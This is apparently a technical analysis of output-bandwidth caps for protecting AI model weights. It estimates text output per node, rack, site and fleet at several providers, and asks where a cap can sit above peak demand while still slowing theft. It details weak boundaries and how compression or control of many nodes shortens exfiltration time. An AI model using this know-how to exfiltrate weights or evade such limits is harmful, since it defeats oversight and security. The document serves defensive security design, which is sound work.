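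At the same request rate, an image generator sent far more, with peaks of about 700 kB per second, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image. Video needed less bandwidth than images because each five-second clip took so long to generate that there were long gaps between transfers.

For faster hardware, NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 2.07 images per second on one B200 chip running Stable Diffusion XL, the image generator used in the MIRI study. At 1.4 MB per image, eight such chips would send out about 23 MB per second. The generator's weights are about 7 GB, so the chips would send out that much data in about five minutes. An output cap can therefore do almost nothing to protect such a model's weights. A provider that ran it behind the same boundary as a language model would have to raise the cap for both, so image generation needs a boundary of its own.

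The MIRI study has clear limits as evidence about real services. It used small models under light load, it measured traffic between two servers rather than traffic leaving a data centre, and its monitoring software took a reading only every 15 seconds, which hides short bursts. Still, it supports the idea that text inference needs only kilobytes per second on a small server. Loading the model onto the servers exceeded the proposed limit of 1 MB per second. An output cap mostly avoids this problem, because the weights enter a node when it starts up, but only if the equipment counts incoming and outgoing traffic separately.

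### How much faster racks shorten the time

Many providers now serve large models from racks in which 72 chips share a very fast internal network. A rack of NVIDIA's newest chips, called Vera Rubin, has about 20 TB of fast memory, easily enough to hold a complete leading model. The rack counts as a full serving node because it contains everything a thief needs, and only prompts and answers have to enter or leave it.

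MLPerf, an industry benchmark, provides the best comparison between hardware generations. In the September 2026 results that NVIDIA lists, a Vera Rubin rack ran DeepSeek-R1 at 1,175,890 tokens per second while giving each user at least 12.5 tokens per second. NVIDIA's tables do not show whether the total includes prompt tokens, but MLPerf's measuring software counts the tokens in the responses. Including prompts would make little difference, since the test is mostly maths, science and programming questions, for which R1 writes long answers to short prompts.

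The rack would send out 4.7 MB of text per second, so it would take 40 hours to send out 671 GB, the size of R1's weights. Four racks of the previous generation, GB300, reached 2,028,030 tokens per second. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports 99% scaling efficiency for a four-rack GB300 system, so dividing by four gives a reasonable estimate of about 507,000 tokens per second per rack.

| System | Chips | Output tokens per second | Text output | Time to match 671 GB |
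|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 node, 2025 | 8 | 5,700 | 23 kB/s | 341 days |
| H800 node, DeepSeek, February 2025 | 8 | 14,800 | 59 kB/s | 131 days |
| H100 node, SGLang, May 2025 | 8 | 22,282 | 89 kB/s | 87 days |
| B200 node, MLPerf, September 2026 | 8 | 56,121 | 224 kB/s | 35 days |
| GB300 rack, MLPerf, September 2026 | 72 | 507,000 | 2.0 MB/s | 3.8 days |
| Vera Rubin rack, MLPerf, September 2026 | 72 | 1,175,890 | 4.7 MB/s | 1.7 days |

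The Vera Rubin rack's output is about 79 times that of DeepSeek's H800 node. The rack has nine times as many chips, 72 instead of eight, and each chip produces nearly nine times as much. Part of the gain per chip came from software. In NVIDIA's September 2025 results, a GB300 chip produced 2,907 tokens per second on the corresponding R1 test. A year later, the same type of chip produced about 7,040, or 2.4 times as many. A cap set to fit last year's peak would therefore now be too low even for a provider that had bought no new hardware.

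The rack's output could match the size of R1's weights in less than 40 hours. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up only 336 GB, which the rack would send as text in 20 hours. If a thief compressed them to 50 GB, they would equal three hours of text output. If the rack sent streamed messages of 290 bytes per token instead of plain text, its output would match the full 671 GB in 33 minutes.

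But R1 is small by current standards, and results for a larger model look very different. NVIDIA (2026) describes a November 2026 test of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 32 Vera Rubin chips. The test used coding and office tasks in which an AI agent takes many steps and has to keep track of everything it has done. The median conversation held about 30,000 tokens at the first response and about 200,000 by the 300th.

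The 32 chips handled 1,024 requests at a time, at about 50 tokens per second each, and produced 41,414 tokens per second in total. This total must cover output only, because it is slightly less than the number of requests times the speed and would be many times higher if it included such long inputs. The output is 166 kB of text per second. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so the weight-equivalent time is 109 days. If output grew in proportion to the number of chips, a full rack of 72 would take about 48 days. On that rack, the time for a copy compressed to 1 TB would be about 31 days.

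The same rack would therefore take less than two days to send out as many bytes as the weights with R1, and more than six weeks with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's larger file explains only a factor of 2.3, and the rest comes from its lower output. Output is lower because Kimi K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token, its users receive tokens faster, and the long conversations fill the memory with caches. The older GB300 chips produced even less under these conditions. At a slightly higher speed per user, 48 of them produced only 2,210 tokens, or about 9 kB of text, per second, and would need more than five years to match the weights.

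Leading closed models are probably closer to Kimi K3 than to R1, both in size and in how people use them. In a SemiAnalysis benchmark built from real coding-agent sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens. For a single new rack, weeks therefore seem a better guess than days. A provider could get more tokens out of the rack by serving each user more slowly, for instance when processing large jobs overnight, but probably not enough to bring the time down to days. On R1, lowering the required speed from about 67 tokens per second to 12.5 raised the Vera Rubin rack's output by a factor of only 1.8.

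## How much does a whole fleet send out in a day?

The comparison looks much worse for the defender for a whole fleet than for a single node. DeepSeek has published enough data about one day of its service to calculate how much worse, and the largest providers have disclosed enough for rough estimates.

### DeepSeek's fleet on one day in 2025

DeepSeek's account, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud reposted, says the fleet processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in the same 24 hours that its node rates cover. The fleet used 226.75 nodes on average and 278 at peak. At night, when fewer people used the service, DeepSeek moved some nodes to research and training.

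These totals agree with the rates per node. A decoding node that writes 14,800 tokens per second writes 1.28 billion a day, so writing 168 billion tokens takes about 131 nodes. A prefill node that reads 73,700 tokens per second reads 6.37 billion a day, so reading 608 billion takes about 96. The total is 227 nodes, almost exactly the reported average.

The match is so close that DeepSeek probably calculated the node rates from the totals, which would make it weak evidence that the totals are right. But the match does show that DeepSeek's input figures count cached text in full. About 342 billion of the input tokens, or 56%, were text the system had already processed, so it could load the stored results from disk. If the prefill rate left out these tokens, the fleet would have needed only about 42 prefill nodes, and the sum would fall more than 50 nodes short.

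At four bytes per token, the output was

168 billion × 4 bytes = 672 GB

The fleet thus sent out about 671 GB of text a day, the size of one copy of the model's weights. A single decoding node would have needed 131 days to send that much, and DeepSeek had about 131 decoding nodes.

The fleet's text output averaged 7.8 MB (62 megabits) per second, which a home fibre connection could carry. DeepSeek put the cost of the fleet at $87,072 for the day, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That is about $130 per gigabyte of text.

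Most of the 672 GB probably left the fleet, because DeepSeek shows users R1's reasoning as well as its answers. The same output would have been about 350 GB as token numbers. As streamed messages of 290 bytes per token, it would have been 49 TB, or 73 copies of the weights. A thief who had compressed the weights to 250 GB would have needed to send only as much data as the fleet sent as text in nine hours.

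At the same rate, the fleet would send out about 365 times as much data in a year as the weights contain, which is within the few orders of magnitude Greenblatt expected.

### What the largest providers have disclosed

Larger companies usually publish the number of tokens they "process", which combines input and output. Google said in May 2026 that it processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, or about 103 trillion a day. Its APIs accounted for 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, which is a little over a quarter of the total.

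Google has since updated the API figure to about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. By late October it was nearly 32 billion a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

The total for all products has probably grown at a similar pace. In the third quarter of 2025, the APIs processed 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month. Google (2025) put the total at over 1.3 quadrillion a month, so the APIs' share was about a quarter. If it is still a quarter, Google now processes about 180 trillion tokens a day.

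OpenAI's API processed over 15 billion tokens a minute in early 2026, or about 22 trillion a day. These figures exclude ChatGPT, which accounts for a large part of the company's traffic. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

### Why these totals overstate the text sent out

Most of Google's 46 trillion daily tokens are input, so its API customers receive far less text than the 184 TB a day that four bytes per token would give. A model keeps no memory between requests, so each new request in a conversation has to include everything said so far, and the provider counts it again every time.

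AI agents make this effect extreme. In NVIDIA's test of Kimi K3, where the median conversation grew from about 30,000 to 200,000 tokens over 300 responses, the model would read roughly

300 × 115,000 = 34.5 million tokens

where 115,000 is the average length of the conversation. The conversation itself grew by only 170,000 tokens. Even if the model had written every one of them, its output would be 0.5% of the tokens processed. The real share would be lower still, because agents also add the files they open and the results of the programs they run.

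Caching saves the provider most of the work of rereading the same text, but the cached tokens can still count towards the total, as they do in DeepSeek's figures. Growth in the token count may therefore come mainly from conversations getting longer.

Some output, such as hidden reasoning, stays inside the provider's network too. If a model wrote two tokens of hidden reasoning for each token of its answer, only a third of its output would reach the customer. When an agent uses a search engine or programming environment that the provider runs, its instructions to those tools may also stay inside. Google's total for all products may include the company's own use of its models, which Pichai says has greatly sped up its software development.

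Images and video, by contrast, lead to an underestimate of the bytes sent. Google's totals cover a range of its models, and four bytes per token is far too low for a picture. The estimates below cover text only.

### What share of the tokens is output?

In DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, output made up 168 billion of 776 billion tokens, or 22%. That share was high even then, partly because R1 writes long reasoning and partly because many people used the service for ordinary chat, where a short question can produce a long answer.

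Outside estimates of larger providers often assume 10%, a reasonable round number for a mix of uses. Some common benchmarks use a similar ratio, such as SemiAnalysis' test with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. But test designers choose these ratios, so they are weak evidence about what customers do.

More recent evidence points to a much lower output share for programming and agents. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* puts Claude Sonnet 5's traffic there in November 2026 at 98.4% input and 1.6% output, with 86.1% of the input cached. The same page lists an average price of $2.13 per million tokens, which is about what this mix would cost at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, before any discount for caching.

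The page lists several other Claude models at exactly 80% input and 20% output, with no caching figures. Different models are very unlikely to have identical traffic, so 80/20 is probably a default for missing data, and those rows are not good evidence for DeepSeek's 22%.

This is a narrow sample, covering one model on OpenRouter, a marketplace whose customers are mostly developers. Still, the 1.6% figure is consistent with the arithmetic for long agent conversations. For a large provider, most plausible values fall between 2% and 20%, with API traffic probably in the lower half of that range.

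| Provider | Tokens processed per day | Text at 2% output | Text at 10% output | Text at 20% output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 3.7 TB | 18 TB | 37 TB |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 103 trillion | 8.3 TB | 41 TB | 83 TB |
| OpenAI, API, early 2026 | 22 trillion | 1.7 TB | 8.6 TB | 17 TB |

Uncertainty about the output share alone changes each estimate by a factor of 10, much more than the difference between OpenAI's API and Google's. A provider can easily remove this uncertainty because it bills input and output separately.

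ChatGPT would add substantially to OpenAI's figure. If its 1.2 billion weekly users each received three 500-token answers a day, which is only a guess, the answers would total 1.8 trillion tokens, or 7.2 TB, a day. That is more than the API's output at 2% and nearly as much as at 10%. Chat produces far fewer tokens than agents do, but a much larger share of its tokens reaches the user.

### Estimating Anthropic's output from its revenue

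Revenue gives a rough idea of how much text Anthropic sends out. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an updated version showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. That is about $185 million a day.

If all of this money came from traffic like Sonnet 5's on OpenRouter, discounts for cached text would lower the average input price from $2 to about $0.48 per million tokens. Input and output together would then average about $0.63 per million tokens, so $185 million would pay for roughly 290 trillion tokens a day. About 1.6% of those tokens, or 4.7 trillion, would be output, which is about 19 TB of text.

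This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Anthropic's most capable models cost more than Sonnet 5. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $25 per million output tokens even at the reduced rate for bulk jobs. If all the revenue came from tokens at two and a half times Sonnet's prices, the output would be under 8 TB. The output could be higher than estimated if much of the revenue came from Haiku 5.5, which costs much less than Sonnet 5, or from subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee and may get more tokens for their money than API customers.

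Meta's usage provides a second, equally rough check. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta used 70 trillion tokens a month in February 2026 and estimates that Meta accounts for 3–5% of Anthropic's business. If all those tokens went through Claude, and Meta's share of tokens matched its share of revenue, Anthropic would have processed 50 to 83 trillion tokens a day. If 1.6% of those were output, Anthropic would have sent out 3 to 5 TB of text a day. Meta probably used other models as well, which would lower the figure, but Anthropic's business has grown since February, which would raise it.

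Together, the two methods suggest that Anthropic sends out between 3 and 20 TB of text a day. Like Google and OpenAI, it probably sends out more bytes of text each day than its largest model's weights take up.

### Two public estimates

Roy Rinberg, a computer scientist who works on detecting weight theft, estimates that a large provider sends out about 1 TB of text a day. One of his footnotes mistakenly converts a trillion tokens at two bytes each into 500 GB, by dividing by two instead of multiplying. The correct result is 2 TB, twice his estimate. At four bytes per token, it would be 4 TB.

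A terabyte a day is too low for the largest providers now. It is 250 billion tokens of text, only about one and a half times what DeepSeek's small fleet generated in a day in early 2025. Even the lowest figure in the table, for OpenAI's API at 2% output, is 1.7 TB, and that excludes ChatGPT. A terabyte a day is much more plausible for a single model or site at a large provider.

Another public estimate puts Google's output in mid-2025 at 200 TB a month, or 7 TB a day. It is based on a quadrillion tokens a month, with a tenth of them output at two bytes each. The token count is sound, since Google announced 980 trillion a month in July 2025. Two bytes per token is too low for plain text, and four bytes would raise the result to about 13 TB a day. But an output share of 5.5% would bring it back to 7 TB, so the estimate is reasonable for its time even if two of its assumptions are doubtful.

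The same estimate was much less accurate when extrapolated. Google's monthly total had roughly doubled in the two months before July 2025, and at that pace it would have grown 16-fold in eight months. In the ten months to May 2026, it grew only about 3.3-fold. On the original assumptions, Google's output would then have been about 23 TB a day, whereas a 16-fold increase would have made it more than 100 TB.

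### Why the total has to be divided

A provider that sends out 20 TB a day takes 72 minutes to send as much data as the weights of a model with an effective size of 1 TB. But this comparison overstates how hard it is to cap output, because no provider has to send all of that data through one boundary, and much of it comes from models that a thief would value less.

Traffic can be spread unevenly over a company's models, as it is at Google. Pichai calls the fast and cheap Flash models the "workhorse" of the Gemini series. According to Rijo, people with free Gemini accounts have been limited to Flash-Lite, a still cheaper model, since October 2026. Consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon, and Google at first restricted Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model at the time, to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The most valuable weights may therefore produce only a small part of the text,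 at least in the first weeks after a release.

DeepSeek's daily total also combines two models, V3 and R1, which have different weights. The fleet sent out as much data as one set of weights contains, but a thief might want both sets. If each model had written half of the text, each would have taken about two days to send out as much data as its own weights contain.

A large provider also runs the same model at several sites, each with at least one complete copy of the weights. A boundary around one site has to let through only the text that this site produces. Suppose that a provider sends out 20 TB a day, that its best model writes a fifth of this, and that ten sites share the model's traffic equally:

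| Output included | Text per day | Time to match 3 TB | Time to match 1 TB | Time to match 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models at all sites | 20 TB | 3.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Best model at all sites | 4 TB | 18 hours | 6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Best model at one site | 0.4 TB | 7.5 days | 2.5 days | 12 hours |

Dividing by model and site lengthens the time 50-fold only if the network enforces those divisions. If all the models at a site share one outgoing connection with one cap, the cap has to be high enough for their combined output, and a thief can use all of it to send the weights of the best model. To prevent this, the provider would have to give that model its own nodes and connection, which makes it harder to move spare chips between models when demand changes.

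Dividing by site has a similar difficulty, because sites exchange data with one another as well as with customers. Cloud companies are also working to link their sites more closely. Pichai describes a Google network that can join a million chips at several sites into one supercomputer. If a thief can send the weights from a tightly capped site to one with a looser cap, the first cap does little good. A boundary around a site therefore has to cover its links to the provider's other sites, even though those links may carry far more data than customers receive.

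Sites run by other companies may also matter. A developer whose model runs in another company's cloud has to count that traffic, and the copies of the weights behind it, separately from its own. Microsoft's Foundry service, for example, offers models from several developers, including OpenAI. The investor Tunguz, in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, quotes Microsoft's figure of 100 trillion tokens in one quarter of 2025. Half of them came in a single month, an average of about 1.7 trillion a day.

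## Where can a cap sit above peak demand and still make theft slow?

A cap has to be high enough that customers never notice it and low enough that sending out the weights would take a thief longer than the defender needs to respond. At some boundaries no cap meets both conditions, and a short calculation identifies those boundaries.

### The condition a cap has to meet

Customers determine the lowest possible cap. The boundary must let through the most text its servers ever produce, with some margin:

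cap ≥ headroom × peak tokens per second × bytes per token

The highest useful cap depends on the thief. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, give the principle in its simplest form: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. The permitted rates of all the boundaries a thief controls add up, so

shortest transfer time = effective size / (boundaries controlled × cap)

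The cap is workable only if this time exceeds the defender's response time, which runs from the first stolen byte until someone cuts the connection. Putting the lowest possible cap into the second formula gives a single test:

weight-equivalent time / response time > headroom × boundaries controlled

The weight-equivalent time in this test is how long the servers, at peak output, would take to send as much data as the effective size of the weights. Suppose it is 100 days and the defender responds in two days, so the left side of the test is 50. The cap then works against a thief who controls fewer than 25 boundaries if the headroom is 2, or at most 12 if the headroom is 4. Halving either the response time or the peak output would double the left side.

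Like the basic formula, the test assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance.

### DeepSeek's service as a worked example

DeepSeek's decoding nodes wrote an average of 14,800 tokens per second, or 59 kB of text. DeepSeek did not publish a peak for each node, so a cap could be set at twice the average, which is 118 kB per second or about 10 GB a day. That is about a third higher than the 22,282 tokens per second (89 kB) that LMSYS reported for a similar node under easier conditions.

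| Boundary | Cap | 671 GB (as published) | 250 GB (middle case) | 42 GB (16 times smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 118 kB/s | 66 days | 24 days | 4.1 days |
| Group of 18 nodes | 2.1 MB/s | 3.6 days | 33 hours | 5.5 hours |
| All 131 decoding nodes | 15.5 MB/s | 12 hours | 4.5 hours | 45 minutes |

The last column corresponds to half a bit per parameter, the level that Brown and colleagues assumed in their simulated thefts.

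If the defender needs two days to respond, the cap around one node slows theft enough at all three sizes, but the cap around all the decoding nodes doesn't at any of them. For the published weights, the node caps are enough if the thief controls at most 32 of the 131 nodes. The limit is 12 nodes for the 250 GB copy and two for the 42 GB copy.

No DeepSeek node held the whole model, so the smallest unit the company could realistically have capped was the group of 18 nodes. That cap would have given the defender two days only if the thief sent the weights almost uncompressed.

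### A current rack and a larger model

With newer hardware, the rack is a better place for the boundary. Shan and colleagues explain that a rack of 72 chips can keep all the traffic between a model's experts on its internal links. A limit on what leaves the rack therefore doesn't interfere with the model's calculations.

Three measurements suggest that such a rack sends out roughly 350 to 500 kB of text per second when it runs a large model. Scaling NVIDIA's test of Kimi K3 from 32 Vera Rubin chips to 72 gives about 93,000 output tokens, or 373 kB, per second. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 11,056 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the older GB300 rack. Only a ninth of those are output, so the rack sends out up to 354 kB per second. NVIDIA also reports that each GB300 chip can serve 57.5 AI agents at once on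 V4 Pro, or 4,140 per rack. If all of them wrote constantly at 30 tokens per second, the slowest speed tier in that test, the rack would send out about 500 kB per second.

The models, chips and conversation lengths differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but a few hundred kilobytes per second seems a reasonable figure for one rack. For racks, the table below uses the Kimi K3 rate with twofold headroom. For sites, it uses the earlier example of a provider whose best model generates 4 TB a day, split equally among ten sites, and sets the cap at twice the average.

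| Boundary | Cap | 3 TB | 1 TB | 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack | 0.75 MB/s | 47 days | 16 days | 3.1 days |
| One site, best model only | 9.3 MB/s | 3.8 days | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| All ten sites | 93 MB/s | 9 hours | 3 hours | 36 minutes |

The pattern is the same as for DeepSeek. A rack passes the two-day test at every size, a site passes only if the thief sends all 3 TB, and the fleet fails at every size.

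The site row may be optimistic. A comment under Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts the output of one data centre at 1 to 10 TB a day. That figure is probably too high, because it covers all of a provider's models and comes from the extrapolation for Google described earlier. If it is right, though, a site's output would match the size of a 1 TB model within a day, even before adding any headroom to the cap.

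The rack row depends on how the provider uses its racks. In SemiAnalysis' fastest GB300 configuration, only eight of every 32 chips decoded, and the other 24 read prompts. A rack that only decoded, at the same speed per chip, would send out four times as much text, about 1.4 MB per second. The racks that read prompts could not have a tight cap, because they would have to send users' caches to the decoding rack. A rack that does both jobs keeps the caches inside and can work with a lower cap.

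A provider that moves models between racks also has to change the caps. At the fastest published speed for DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin rack, a cap with twofold headroom is 9.4 MB per second. If the provider then loaded a 1 TB model onto the same rack without changing the cap, a thief could send out the model in 30 hours instead of 16 days.

### Why node caps are not enough

Despite the wide margin around a single node, capping each node separately would not make theft slow if an attacker controlled many of them. Serving nodes are nearly identical, so a software flaw that lets an attacker into one probably lets the attacker into many, and an attacker who takes over the system that installs software on the nodes can control all of them. A thief who controlled 1,000 racks would have to send only 1 GB of a 1 TB model from each, which would take 22 minutes at 0.75 MB per second.

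Node caps work best against attacks that are hard to repeat, such as tampering with one server or bribing a technician who can reach a few machines. Against an attacker who controls every node at a site, the only useful limit is one around the site. With caps at both levels,

rate out of the site ≤ the smaller of (nodes controlled × node cap) and the site cap

The site cap therefore further limits the site's total output only if it is lower than the sum of the node caps. It can usually be set lower because the nodes do not all peak at the same time.

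Imagine 100 nodes that each send 100 kB per second on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 50 kB. If each node's cap is four standard deviations above its average, it is 300 kB per second, and the 100 caps add up to 30 MB per second. If the nodes vary independently, their combined output averages 10 MB per second with a standard deviation of only 0.5 MB, because independent variation grows with the square root of the number of nodes:

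√100 × 50 kB = 500 kB

Four standard deviations above the average is then 12 MB per second. A site cap at that level makes theft through all 100 nodes take two and a half times as long as the node caps alone would. No site cap could triple the time, because the cap must stay above the average demand of 10 MB per second.

The gain for DeepSeek would have been smaller. Its fleet peaked at 278 nodes, of which about 161 were decoding if the split between the two phases stayed constant. At the average rate per node, the decoding nodes would have sent out 9.5 MB per second. Their individual caps would have totaled 19 MB per second, enough to send the 671 GB of weights in 9.8 hours. A shared cap 20% above the peak would have been a useful improvement, extending this to about 16 hours, but a single node at its own cap would have needed 66 days.

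No single cable carries the output of a whole fleet, so a fleet cap needs a different mechanism. A central system could add up the counts from all sites and lower each site's limit when the total rises too fast. Attackers can break into complicated software like this, so each site would still need a fixed limit that the central system cannot raise.

Providers can also divide their systems by purpose. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt described an inner data centre that holds the weights, an intermediate one where approved researchers work, and an outer one that sends answers to users. The inner centre can upload only limited amounts to the other two, as can the intermediate centre to the outside. Much research data can stay in the intermediate centre, so heavy internal use doesn't have to raise the outermost cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest a similar division by capability,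 with stricter limits around more capable models.

### What the headroom has to cover

The largest regular variation in demand is the daily cycle. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined this cycle in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In each of five regions, the number of requests varied over the day by a factor of between 2.9 and 32.6. For all five regions combined, the factor was only 1.29, because people in different time zones are busy at different hours. The 32.6 probably comes from a region with few users, where a handful of requests makes a large difference.

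Xia and colleagues also calculated that a provider could spend 40.5% less on chips if it planned for the combined peak instead of each region's peak separately. Since cost is proportional to the number of chips, the combined peak must have been about 60% of the sum of the regional peaks. A limit on the whole fleet could therefore be about 40% lower than the sum of the site caps. However, WildChat covers people chatting, and agents that work through the night may already make demand flatter than it is in that data.

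Xia and colleagues' system achieves the saving by passing requests from an overloaded region to one with spare capacity. This can help the defender, because the provider needs fewer chips and keeps them busier, so the peak at each site is closer to the average. The load balancers, which assign requests to servers, pass requests to one another across regions. If they sit outside the boundary around the weights, only prompts and answers have to cross it.

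Failures require extra room. If one of N equal sites goes down and the others take over its traffic, each of them has to handle

N / (N − 1)

times its usual load. That is 11% more with ten sites and twice as much with two. The fleet's total stays the same, so a fleet limit needs no extra room for failures.

Unlike a site, a node has a firm maximum rate at which it can generate text, set by its hardware and software. A provider can measure this rate and set the cap slightly above it, so that no surge in demand can reach the cap. The main risk is that software updates raise the maximum, as they did for the GB300 chip. Raising the cap with each tested update is safer than allowing for several years of improvements at once.

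A node would also send out about 25% more data if all its users switched from a mix of languages to Chinese, unless it sent token numbers instead of text.

Finally, the boundary has to let through traffic other than answers. Greenblatt expected administrators' connections to be tiny, but incoming prompts also cause outgoing traffic. The internet's main transmission protocol, TCP, confirms that data has arrived, typically with one short message for every two full packets. Claude Sonnet 5's traffic on OpenRouter had about 61 input tokens for every output token, or roughly 250 bytes of prompt for each 4 bytes of answer. The confirmations for 250 bytes take about 5 bytes, more than the answer. A thief could hide data in them, so the equipment has to count them too. Greenblatt assumed a purpose-built protocol, which could avoid most of this overhead.

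Logging could increase the outgoing data about 60-fold if the nodes sent full transcripts, including the prompts, to a monitoring system outside the boundary. The prompts already pass through the gateway outside, so the gateway can record them instead. Brown and colleagues suggest something similar for services that combine text with pictures. The provider can assemble the final result on separate servers, so the limit around the language model only has to allow for text.

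### Letting bursts through without raising the long-run rate

A simple cap has to exceed the highest peak, even if that peak lasts only ten minutes a day, and a thief can use the spare room the rest of the time. The token bucket, a standard tool in network engineering, avoids this. Its "tokens" are permissions to send a byte, not language-model tokens, so they are called credits below.

The bucket gains r credits per second until it holds b credits, and then it is full. Each outgoing byte uses up one credit. When the bucket is empty, the limiter delays or discards further data until new credits arrive. In any period of t seconds, the most that can get out is

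b + r × t bytes

The first term allows for bursts, and the second limits the long-run rate.

Suppose a site sends 5 MB per second on average, but surges to 15 MB per second for ten minutes now and then. A simple cap would have to be at least 15 MB per second, and a thief could send out 1 TB in 18.5 hours. With a bucket, the steady rate can be 7.5 MB per second. A surge then uses 7.5 MB per second more than the bucket gains, so ten minutes require

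7.5 MB × 600 = 4.5 GB

of stored credits. The thief now needs almost 37 hours. The burst allowance itself saves the thief only ten minutes, the time in which 4.5 GB of new credits would have arrived anyway. After a surge, ordinary traffic leaves 2.5 MB per second unused, so the bucket is full again in half an hour.

A larger bucket can also cover the daily cycle. If the site sends 7.5 MB per second during eight busy hours, a steady rate of 6 MB per second leaves a shortfall of 43 GB, which credits saved overnight can cover. If the bucket holds 48 GB, to allow for a surge during the busy hours, the thief needs 44 hours to steal the weights. The theoretical limit is 56 hours, when the steady rate equals average demand. The defender can therefore measure headroom against average demand instead of peak demand.

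The burst allowance must stay well below the effective size of the weights. At half a bit per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 42 GB, so a burst allowance of 48 GB would let a thief send the whole model as fast as the cable allowed. The site therefore also needs a fixed limit on its sending speed. At 15 MB per second, sending the 42 GB would take about 47 minutes.

Some providers may prefer a budget for a fixed period, such as 600 GB a day. If the budget resets at midnight, a thief can send 600 GB before midnight and another 400 GB after. At 15 MB per second, the full 1 TB still takes 18.5 hours, the same as with no budget. If the budget instead always covers the previous 24 hours, the thief has to wait after the first 600 GB, and the transfer takes about 31 hours.

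A budget over a longer period is useful only when it is smaller than the weights. The site in the example sends out 3 TB in an ordinary week, so a weekly budget could not stop a thief from taking 1 TB in a day or two. A single rack at full load sends out only about 225 GB a week, and a budget of 270 GB for any seven days would raise the minimum time to take 1 TB from 16 days to 24.

The service stops when its budget runs out, so staff need a way to extend the budget, and an attacker may try to misuse that procedure. All of these limits also leave the most unused room at night, when customers need the least. As a complement, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends requiring every message that leaves an inference server to match an incoming request.

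### The bandwidth limit in the SL5 standard

The most detailed public specification of an output cap is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published by the nonprofit SL5 Task Force in March 2026. SL5 is the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft places every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building or campus. Hardware limits how much data can flow out of the enclave, and this limit is meant to hold even if nobody notices the theft and every other measure fails.

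A hardware limit can be as simple as a slow network link, which needs no software to enforce it. The 0.75 MB per second for one rack is 6 megabits per second, which fits within the 10 megabits per second of the Ethernet connections that offices used in the 1980s. A link with that maximum speed would need at least nine days to carry 1 TB.

Thiergart and colleagues say the limit depends mainly on the models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Otherwise, the organisation needs other controls. Their draft gives no number for the limit, and they tell organisations to choose one based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that theft becomes "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The appendix leaves open the specific thresholds and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The tables above show that this last choice can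 change the transfer time more than tenfold.

The assumption is easier to satisfy under SL5 than in a public service, because the enclaves sit inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do AI research internally. If such a company wants the theft of 1 TB to take at least 90 days, it has to cap output at 129 kB per second. With twofold headroom and four bytes per token, the model can write about 16,000 tokens per second at peak, enough for some 320 agents that each write 50 tokens per second without pause. With an effective size of 200 GB, the same target would allow only 64 agents. A company that relied on thousands of AI researchers would need several enclaves or would have to send out less of what they write.

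Such a tight cap also stops the company from moving its own weights over the network. At 129 kB per second, sending a newly trained model from the enclave that trained it to the ones that run it would take months. The draft therefore requires staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices, and it forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Greenblatt also suggested carrying the weights by hand from a training site to a separate site for serving users. This is only a minor inconvenience for a finished model, which fits on a few storage drives. Training a single model at several sites is much harder, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention a daily exchange by physical media as a speculative solution, but concede that such training may be infeasible.

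### When no cap works

A cap above peak demand most clearly fails to slow the theft of private adapters, the small sets of extra weights that specialise a public model. Rinberg's post gives the example of a 100 MB adapter in an organisation whose models send out 1 GB a day. Ordinary traffic adds up to the size of the adapter in 2.4 hours, and a cap at twice that rate would allow theft in as little as 72 minutes. Rinberg based the traffic figure on about 20 colleagues in AI safety, whose use of models and coding agents he estimated at 5 GB a week.

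At four bytes per token, that would be about 9 million tokens a day for each of the 20 people, which is surprisingly large. Much of the traffic may be the wrapping around streamed messages. If all of the traffic in Rinberg's example were streamed at 290 bytes per token, the text alone would be about 14 MB a day and would take a week to match the size of the adapter. With a cap on text at that level, a single long agent session could still use up much of a day's allowance. A cap that made the theft take 30 days would allow about 830,000 tokens a day, or some 1,700 short answers. That might be enough for a small office that only uses chat, but far too little for coding agents.

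Small models with many users have the same problem. In tests listed by NVIDIA, one GB300 rack ran gpt-oss-120B at 1.16 million tokens per second, which is 4.6 MB of text per second. The model's weights are roughly 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the rack would send out that much text in 3.6 hours. OpenAI has made these weights public, but a secret model of the same size would be exposed in this way. Image generators are even more exposed because each image is so large.

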